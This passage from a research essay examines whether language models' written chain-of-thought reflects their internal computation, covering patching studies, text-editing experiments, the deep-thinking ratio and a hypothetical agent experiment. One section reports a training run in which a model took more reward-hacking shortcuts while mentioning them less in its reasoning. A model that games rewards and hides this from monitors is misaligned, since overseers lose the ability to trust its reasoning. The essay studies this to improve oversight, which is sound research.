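- Vectors from the first quarter of the written reasoning worked best, at 33.6 percent in Llama, and those from the last quarter worked worst, at 22.0 percent. If the vectors carried the solution, the later ones should have had more of it.
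- Vectors from verbs worked 41.8 percent of the time. Those from numbers used in calculations worked 13.2 percent of the time.
- When the researchers replaced successful vectors with random ones of the same length, 20.7 percent still led to the correct answer.

The last figure also shows that the vector's content matters, since about four fifths of the successes disappeared. Vectors from a different problem's reasoning would help separate the two explanations, because they could carry the habit of working step by step but not the solution.

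Patches worked best in the middle and late layers. In Llama, the success rate was 19.6 percent in the early layers and about 30 percent in the rest. These rates indicate where a vector can influence the model when it is inserted into a different prompt, but the model may have computed the vector's contents many layers earlier.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved individual features between runs instead of whole vectors. They ran the models on a prompt with three worked examples and on one with only the problem, and used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors into features. Swapping a small set of features from the first run into the second raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Randomly chosen features also helped, so the useful information was spread across many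 features.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that chain-of-thought makes reasoning more faithful in larger models. But they read the vectors at layer 2 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment can show that worked examples put the model in a more useful state, but not whether the steps it writes match its computation. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other, which makes it hard to say what a swap transfers.

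### Experiments that change what they measure

Patching and editing rely on the assumption that a model keeps working the same way after the change. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested this assumption with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They put its reasoning into a standard form, which splits the second number into hundreds, tens and units and adds these one at a time. For 111 + 435, the steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546.

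Kang and colleagues then changed one digit that a step relied on, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641. On average over five steps and 256 sums, the model followed the changed digit 39.3 percent of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. They conclude that in those cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the written reasoning.

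A simpler possibility is that the model ignores the damaged number but still uses the rest of the text. The first "511" is still there after the change, so the model could use that copy to get 541. It could likewise recover the final sum from other numbers nearby.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after a change. They read 60 of the continuations and sorted them by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
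|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3 percent |
| Gave the correct answer despite the error, without correcting the step | 13.3 percent |
| Added an odd step that led back to the correct answer | 10.0 percent |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3 percent |

One of the odd steps came in the sum 252 + 175. After the researchers changed a 1 to a 5, the text contained "252 + 500", and the model wrote "− 325" to reach the correct answer of 427. The model must have had some information about the answer, or at least about the amount left to subtract, before it wrote that step. It might not have had this information in an ordinary run.

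The next experiment suggests that the model behaves differently after the text is changed. For the step that adds the tens, Kang and colleagues ran the altered text but forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered sums. The model then followed the changed digit 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent when it computed its own attention patterns. With patterns from other altered sums, the rate was 14.7 percent, so fixing the patterns doesn't by itself explain the increase. When the model computes its own patterns, it apparently detects the inconsistency and relies less on the altered number.

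The timing across layers agrees with this. When they changed the vector instead of the text, the model mostly followed the change if they made it between layers 5 and 19 of 24. A change before layer 5 left the model enough layers to detect the problem, and a change after layer 19 probably came too late to affect the result.

An experimenter who only edited the text would therefore conclude that the model mostly ignores this step, although the model probably relies on it in ordinary use. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and the sums are easy enough that the model may not need written reasoning at all. But the same problem could affect any experiment that inserts errors, including some that find written reasoning unfaithful. An attribution graph wouldn't reveal the cause either, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

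### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can change the relation between text and computation more permanently. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking such shortcuts is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

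Over the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model still mentioned most shortcuts in some form, but someone searching for the usual words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

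Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. The amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning contains, so the size of the effect might differ in other models.

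The published figures don't measure which layers mattered, so they are evidence only about the content of the text. The model may have planned the silent shortcuts in its layers, or it may have written the code without a plan, and either would give the same counts. The run does show that the text can become less informative about a model's behavior while the model's design, and therefore its opaque serial depth, stays the same.

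### Reading reasoning that never becomes text

Researchers would depend much more on tools for inspecting models' internals if models stopped writing their intermediate steps. Existing tools still apply in principle to continuous latent reasoning, because each step produces an ordinary vector.

The simplest approach is to put that vector through the output matrix and see which tokens it favours. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which introduced a model called Coconut. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The first latent vector favoured the tokens "180" and "9", the first intermediate results of two correct routes, 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9.

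A single written token could have expressed only one of these, so in this example the vector was readable and more informative than text. But the output matrix can miss content that the model uses, as it does in the middle layers of ordinary models. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues was better at finding such content there, but they developed it on a model that reasons in text.

Engels and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which they cut the vectors down to a few likely tokens. DiffusionGemma did as well with those readable tokens alone, so the rest of the vectors probably contains little that it needs for those tasks. A model that relied more heavily on its vectors might fail the test.

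Another option is to move a latent vector into a different prompt and have the model describe it, much as Mehrafarin and colleagues did. Their results suggest, however, that the model may solve the problem from scratch instead of reporting what the vector contained.

Attribution graphs would be harder to extend to latent steps. The replacement features would have to cover the vectors from those steps, which may look unlike anything in ordinary text, and any gaps would accumulate. If a graph captured 90 percent of what mattered in each step and the gaps were independent, only about 35 percent would remain after ten steps. Gaps don't accumulate this way in an ordinary model because each written token gives the researcher a known starting point for the next graph.

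### From a matching step to a number of layers

Even in ordinary models, a graph explains only one token of one response. Explaining every token an agent wrote in a 20,000-token trajectory would take thousands of graphs, and most would probably be unsatisfying if the success rate of one in four held. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and acknowledge that their tools bias the selection. Their trace of 36 + 59 doesn't show how Haiku would add two ten-digit numbers, or how another model adds.

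The larger studies cover more prompts but provide little information about how many layers each step takes. Kudo and colleagues treat a value as computed at the first token where a probe at any layer can decode it with more than 90 percent accuracy. This is a sensible way to find out when the model has computed that B is 5, but they deliberately don't distinguish between layers. The model could have done the addition in three layers or thirty, and "B = 5" would appear at the same place in the text.

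## Relating the written reasoning to layer use

Researchers need a measure of depth for each written token to compare a chain-of-thought with the model's use of layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, a study from Google and the University of Virginia, introduced one in February 2026. The measure is based on the layer at which the model's prediction for a token comes close to its final form. The study tests whether responses with more tokens that settle in late layers are more often correct.

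### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

The method applies the logit lens after every layer. It compares each layer's prediction p with the final prediction q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

H is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many tokens. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

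A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. The token is a deep-thinking token if that layer's number is at least 85 percent of the total number of layers, rounded up. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of generated tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers. Since 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. For example, a token counts if its divergence is 0.8 at layer 20, 0.6 at layer 30 and 0.3 at layer 31. It wouldn't count if the divergence had already fallen to 0.45 at layer 30, although the two cases are nearly the same.

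Under this rule, a prediction counts as settled once it has come close, even if it later moves away. If the divergence drops to 0.4 at layer 12, then climbs to 0.8 and stays above 0.5 until layer 33, the settling depth is still 12. A token can therefore count as shallow even if its prediction changed a lot in the last layers.

### Late settling and correct answers

The study covered eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning-effort settings each, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They answered questions from three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, giving 25 responses to each. For each of the 32 combinations of model variant and question set, the researchers sorted the responses by ratio, divided them into five equal groups, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the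 groups.

The correlation averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. The same calculation with token count gave −0.594, so longer responses were usually worse.

The study also shows that, in one response from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. The tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late, as did the answers "13" and "(D)". After "13" first appeared in the text, it settled earlier when it was repeated. If this pattern holds generally, a reader could guess some of a model's layer use from the text.

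Other ways of finding the tokens that engage late layers give different results. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) looked for tokens with unusually large activations. At layer 20 these were mostly words about the subject, but by layer 30 they were mostly words that organise the reasoning.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

A correlation across five groups can look strong even when the differences between them are tiny. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 78 percent in the lowest group to 82 percent in the highest, the correlation would be 1 across groups but about 0.04 across individual responses.

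Something similar may have happened with length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4 percent of its longest responses right on the MATH-500 problems, only a few points below its best result at any length. Yet *Think Deep, Not Just Long* reports correlations of −0.63 to −0.95 between length and accuracy for the same model. The second paper used harder questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

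The ratio's advantage over length also depends on one model setting, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Shorter responses were more accurate in 29 of the 32 combinations, and in 12 of them brevity predicted accuracy better than the ratio did. All three exceptions came from that setting. Without it, the average correlation would be 0.75 for brevity and 0.68 for the ratio. The study objects that brevity is a purely post hoc measure, which is reasonable because nobody could know in advance which models would be more accurate when their responses were shorter.

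The groups also appear to mix responses to different questions, so the ratio may partly reflect how hard the questions are. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same question. It found that length mattered mainly on questions the model sometimes got right. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), controlling for length changed the median correlation between another internal measure and difficulty on programming problems from −0.41 to 0.03.

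A further experiment in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* does compare responses to the same question. The researchers generated 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this scored 94.7 percent on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 92.7 percent when all 48 responses voted, a difference of less than one question out of 30. The clearer benefit was that the method used roughly half as many tokens, because the researchers measured the ratio on the first 50 tokens and abandoned the unpromising responses.

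That success counts against the claim that the ratio measures effort. The first 50 tokens worked as well as the whole response, but in the examples printed in the paper, the model uses them to restate the problem. It hasn't begun the solution at that point, so a high ratio can hardly indicate how much work went into it, though it may indicate a good way to start.

The correlation also depends on the choice of distance. When the researchers replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 went from 0.869 to −0.698. They attribute this to numerical instability in the KL divergence. The paper also states that starting the last part of the network at a lower layer reduces the ratio. Under the paper's definition, this change can only raise the ratio or leave it the same, because the last part then includes more layers, so either the description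 or the code departs from the formula.

One of the paper's examples shows how the ratio and the total can disagree. GPT-OSS-120B answered the same geometry question twice:

| Response | Tokens | Ratio | Deep-thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (207) | 27,724 | 13.9% | About 3,850 |
| Right (293) | 3,725 | 19.0% | About 710 |

The wrong response has the lower ratio but more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens. If each such token represents extra effort, far more effort went into the wrong response. The ratio measures the share of tokens that settle late, so it can fall just because the model adds easy text.

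Even a reliable correlation with accuracy wouldn't prove that late-settling tokens take more work. In its summary for general readers, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* compares an easy word to an idea settled on the ground floor of a building and a difficult one to an idea revised all the way to the top. But the logit lens only shows when a prediction can be decoded with the output matrix. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested two lenses on written chess reasoning. At layer 28, the Jacobian lens was about 94 percent accurate at identifying the next piece the model would mention, while the logit lens almost never identified it. A token that seems to settle late may therefore have been settled several layers earlier.

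### Trading depth for length

GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high reasoning settings that use the same weights and differ only in the system prompt. In GPT-OSS-120B, higher settings produced longer reasoning and better accuracy but a lower deep-thinking ratio. Within a single setting, however, a higher ratio usually went with better answers.

The researchers suggest that higher settings may shift work from the model's layers to longer written reasoning. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it does not have to compute that result while producing a later token. They add that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

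Dilution could also explain the lower ratio. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens at low effort, 200 of them deep, and 4,000 at high effort, 600 of them deep. The ratio falls from 20 to 15 percent even if no token needs less depth than before, because most of the additional text is connecting words and repeated numbers. The earlier settling of the repeated "13" fits this explanation.

Comparing tokens that do the same job could distinguish between these two explanations. If the number after an equals sign settles at layer 33 at low effort and layer 26 at high effort, the model is probably using longer written reasoning in place of depth. If it settles at layer 33 at both effort levels, the ratio fell because of dilution.

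Some designs explicitly trade written tokens for repeated use of layers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares a model that reasons by running its layers repeatedly with one that writes a token for each step. After 64 steps, the stored results from the written tokens used two to three times as much memory as the repeated layers, whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. An ordinary transformer can make this trade only within its fixed number of layers.

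Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found a case in which more written reasoning doesn't seem to mean less use of the layers. They measure how much a model's vectors change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that alter each vector most. Turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode made its responses much longer and also raised this measure. When they put part of a worked solution in the prompt, the measure fell among both correct and incorrect responses, which they take as a sign that the supplied text replaced internal work. However, their measure is different from settling depth, and it may depend on only one or two layers, because a layer that changes a vector by 40 units gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one that changes it by 30.

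### Follow-up studies

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the main correlation. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* appeared at ICML 2026, and Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invites coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference, but it seems to have no entry for this paper yet.

Three later studies used the ratio or something similar. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) calculated it for three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using a stricter rule that requires a prediction to stay settled. They concluded that the ratio counts too many tokens to be informative by itself. They also identified tokens whose final vectors were unusually informative about the correct answer. On average, 82 percent of these were deep-thinking tokens, but they made up at most about 10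 percent of all deep-thinking tokens. If most tokens in a response are deep-thinking tokens, an overlap of 82 percent could be little better than chance.

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, counted a token as settled at the layer where it became the model's top prediction and remained so. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. Differences in the generated text may explain part of this range. In one run, Llama got stuck in a loop and used only 45 different tokens out of 2,048, and a model can probably predict repeated text at earlier layers.

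Furuya and Tanimura tested their own measure on individual responses instead of groups. On GPQA-Diamond, it distinguished right from wrong answers by GPT-OSS-20B with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for brevity alone. For Qwen3-8B, their measure did better than brevity, with 0.72 against 0.68. It also predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* doesn't report this check for its ratio.

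### What a sound test needs

No study seems to avoid all of these problems. The requirements below are inferences from the problems, not an established protocol, though most have a precedent.

The tasks should have a known number of dependent steps and no shortcuts. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) uses puzzles in which every possible answer appears once, in the same role and at a random place. A probe at the end of the prompt identified the answer 17.8 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The study also trains separate probes for the final answer and for the token the model is about to write, because a "6" found by a probe could be either. Researchers would have to count steps rather than tokens, because a single step such as "X1843=0" can take several tokens, as *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) points out.

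Comparisons between turns need inputs of equal length, which Cui and Luo's agent study lacked. They also need labels for what each token does, because a change in the mix of numbers, copied text and connecting words can otherwise look like a change in depth. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) labels stretches of reasoning by operation, such as recalling a fact or breaking a problem into parts, and compares the same common words across operations.

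Interventions should then confirm what the lens shows. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) describes a simple one, which adds noise to one layer at a time and measures the drop in accuracy. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) steered models towards or away from using a written step. In a Qwen2.5 model, steering worked best at layers 15 to 22, well below the layers that the deep-thinking ratio counts. The layers where a model uses a step may therefore be far from the layers where its next-token prediction settles.

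Measures of depth need to be checked against cases where the answer is already known. The looped model of Gan and colleagues could provide such cases, because its answer can be read after every loop through its layers. On a broad set of tasks, most of its answers settled by the fourth loop, and harder ones settled later. A good measure should reproduce that order. This test would favour the measure, because Gan and colleagues trained the model to give a readable answer after every loop. Researchers should therefore also test the measure on an ordinary transformer trained on the same tasks.

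Finally, the black-box argument depends on whether people can infer layer use from text. Researchers should test this by predicting depth from the text alone and scoring the predictions on runs they didn't use to develop the method. Internal signals don't always reveal much either. When *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) used probes at the 150th token to predict whether a model's reasoning would reach a conclusion, the probe on the best of 28 layers had an AUROC of only 0.608.

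### An experiment on an agent

An experiment of this kind could adapt Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system task. The following design and its numbers are hypothetical.

An agent based on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, manages five folders, one of which contains a contract. Tool messages always report eight swaps, each exchanging the contents of two folders, and the contract moves in 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them. The agent then has to open the folder that holds the contract. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

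The swaps arrive either in one message or over four turns. Researchers add irrelevant text to bring the total input to either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, so they can compare turn 4 with turn 1 at the same length. This gives 16 conditions (4 × 2 × 2) with 200 tasks each, or 3,200 tasks in total. The agent does each task both with and without written reasoning. A program labels every generated token as a new position of the contract, copied text, a connecting word, a tool name or the folder number in the final action. The researchers measure settling depth with both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

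If the agent does the serial work in its written reasoning, it should write a new position for every move, and the tokens for these positions should settle at about the same layer however many moves there are. If it does some of the work in its layers, the folder number in the final action should settle later as the number of moves rises, especially without written reasoning. For example, it might settle at layer 24 after one move and layer 29 after four. With 400 correct answers in each group and a standard deviation of 5 layers, chance would rarely produce a difference in means larger than 0.7 layers. The comparison should leave out wrong answers, because a guess could settle at any layer. Without written reasoning, there may be too few correct answers to analyse after eight moves.

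To check the lens, the researchers create 100 pairs of histories that differ in one swap, so that the contract ends up in different folders. They copy the vector at the last token before the folder number from one run to the other, one layer at a time. Suppose copying at layer 22 changes the agent's choice in 70 pairs, but the lens doesn't show the folder number until layer 31. Then the answer was usually available nine layers before the lens showed it. Copying vectors from histories that differ only in the irrelevant text should change almost nothing.

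For the prediction test, the researchers fit a model to the text and token labels from four fifths of the tasks, without activations. The model predicts settling depths for the remaining tasks and for a new task, such as tracking which employee holds a key. If depths have a standard deviation of 6 layers and the typical error is 3, the text accounts for 75 percent of the variation, because 1 − (3 ÷ 6)² = 0.75. A reader could then infer much of the agent's layer use from the text, at least by this measure. If the typical error is 5.8, the text accounts for only 7 percent, which strongly supports the black-box argument for this agent. The predictions should also be more accurate than guessing the average depth for each label.

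### Who could run it

The experiment requires the weights, the exact input at every turn, the raw reasoning, and software that can read and change vectors. Storage is manageable. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens in each run with reasoning, storing the vectors after all 36 layers would take almost a terabyte, but storing only the settling depths would take about 3 megabytes.

Anyone with suitable hardware could do this with an open model. Furuya and Tanimura note that their method works only on such models because it needs the full hidden states. Even *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, most of whose authors work at Google, tested only open models from other companies.

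For closed models, only the developer and anyone it gives access to could run the full experiment. Customers can make a few indirect measurements. *Exstill* (2026) explains that OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from none to max and that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. Customers can therefore count tokens they may not be able to read. Such counts were enough for Arthur's comparison with people, but they don't measure depth.

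Even the probabilities of the final tokens may be unavailable. One entry in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* couldn't directly replicate another paper's method because Anthropic's interface doesn't return these probabilities.

Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning can't even label the tokens or predict their depth, because the words of a 200-word summary don't correspond to particular tokens in a 5,000-token chain-of-thought. With the raw text, they could try a prediction method developed on an open model, but they couldn't check the results. Hu found differences between models, so the method might not transfer.

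A developer could narrow this gap without releasing its weights by running the experiment and publishing the results, or by giving outside evaluators an interface that returns a settling depth with each token of raw reasoning. The evaluators would still have to trust the developer's calculation, and they couldn't confirm it by intervention unless the interface also let them change the vectors.
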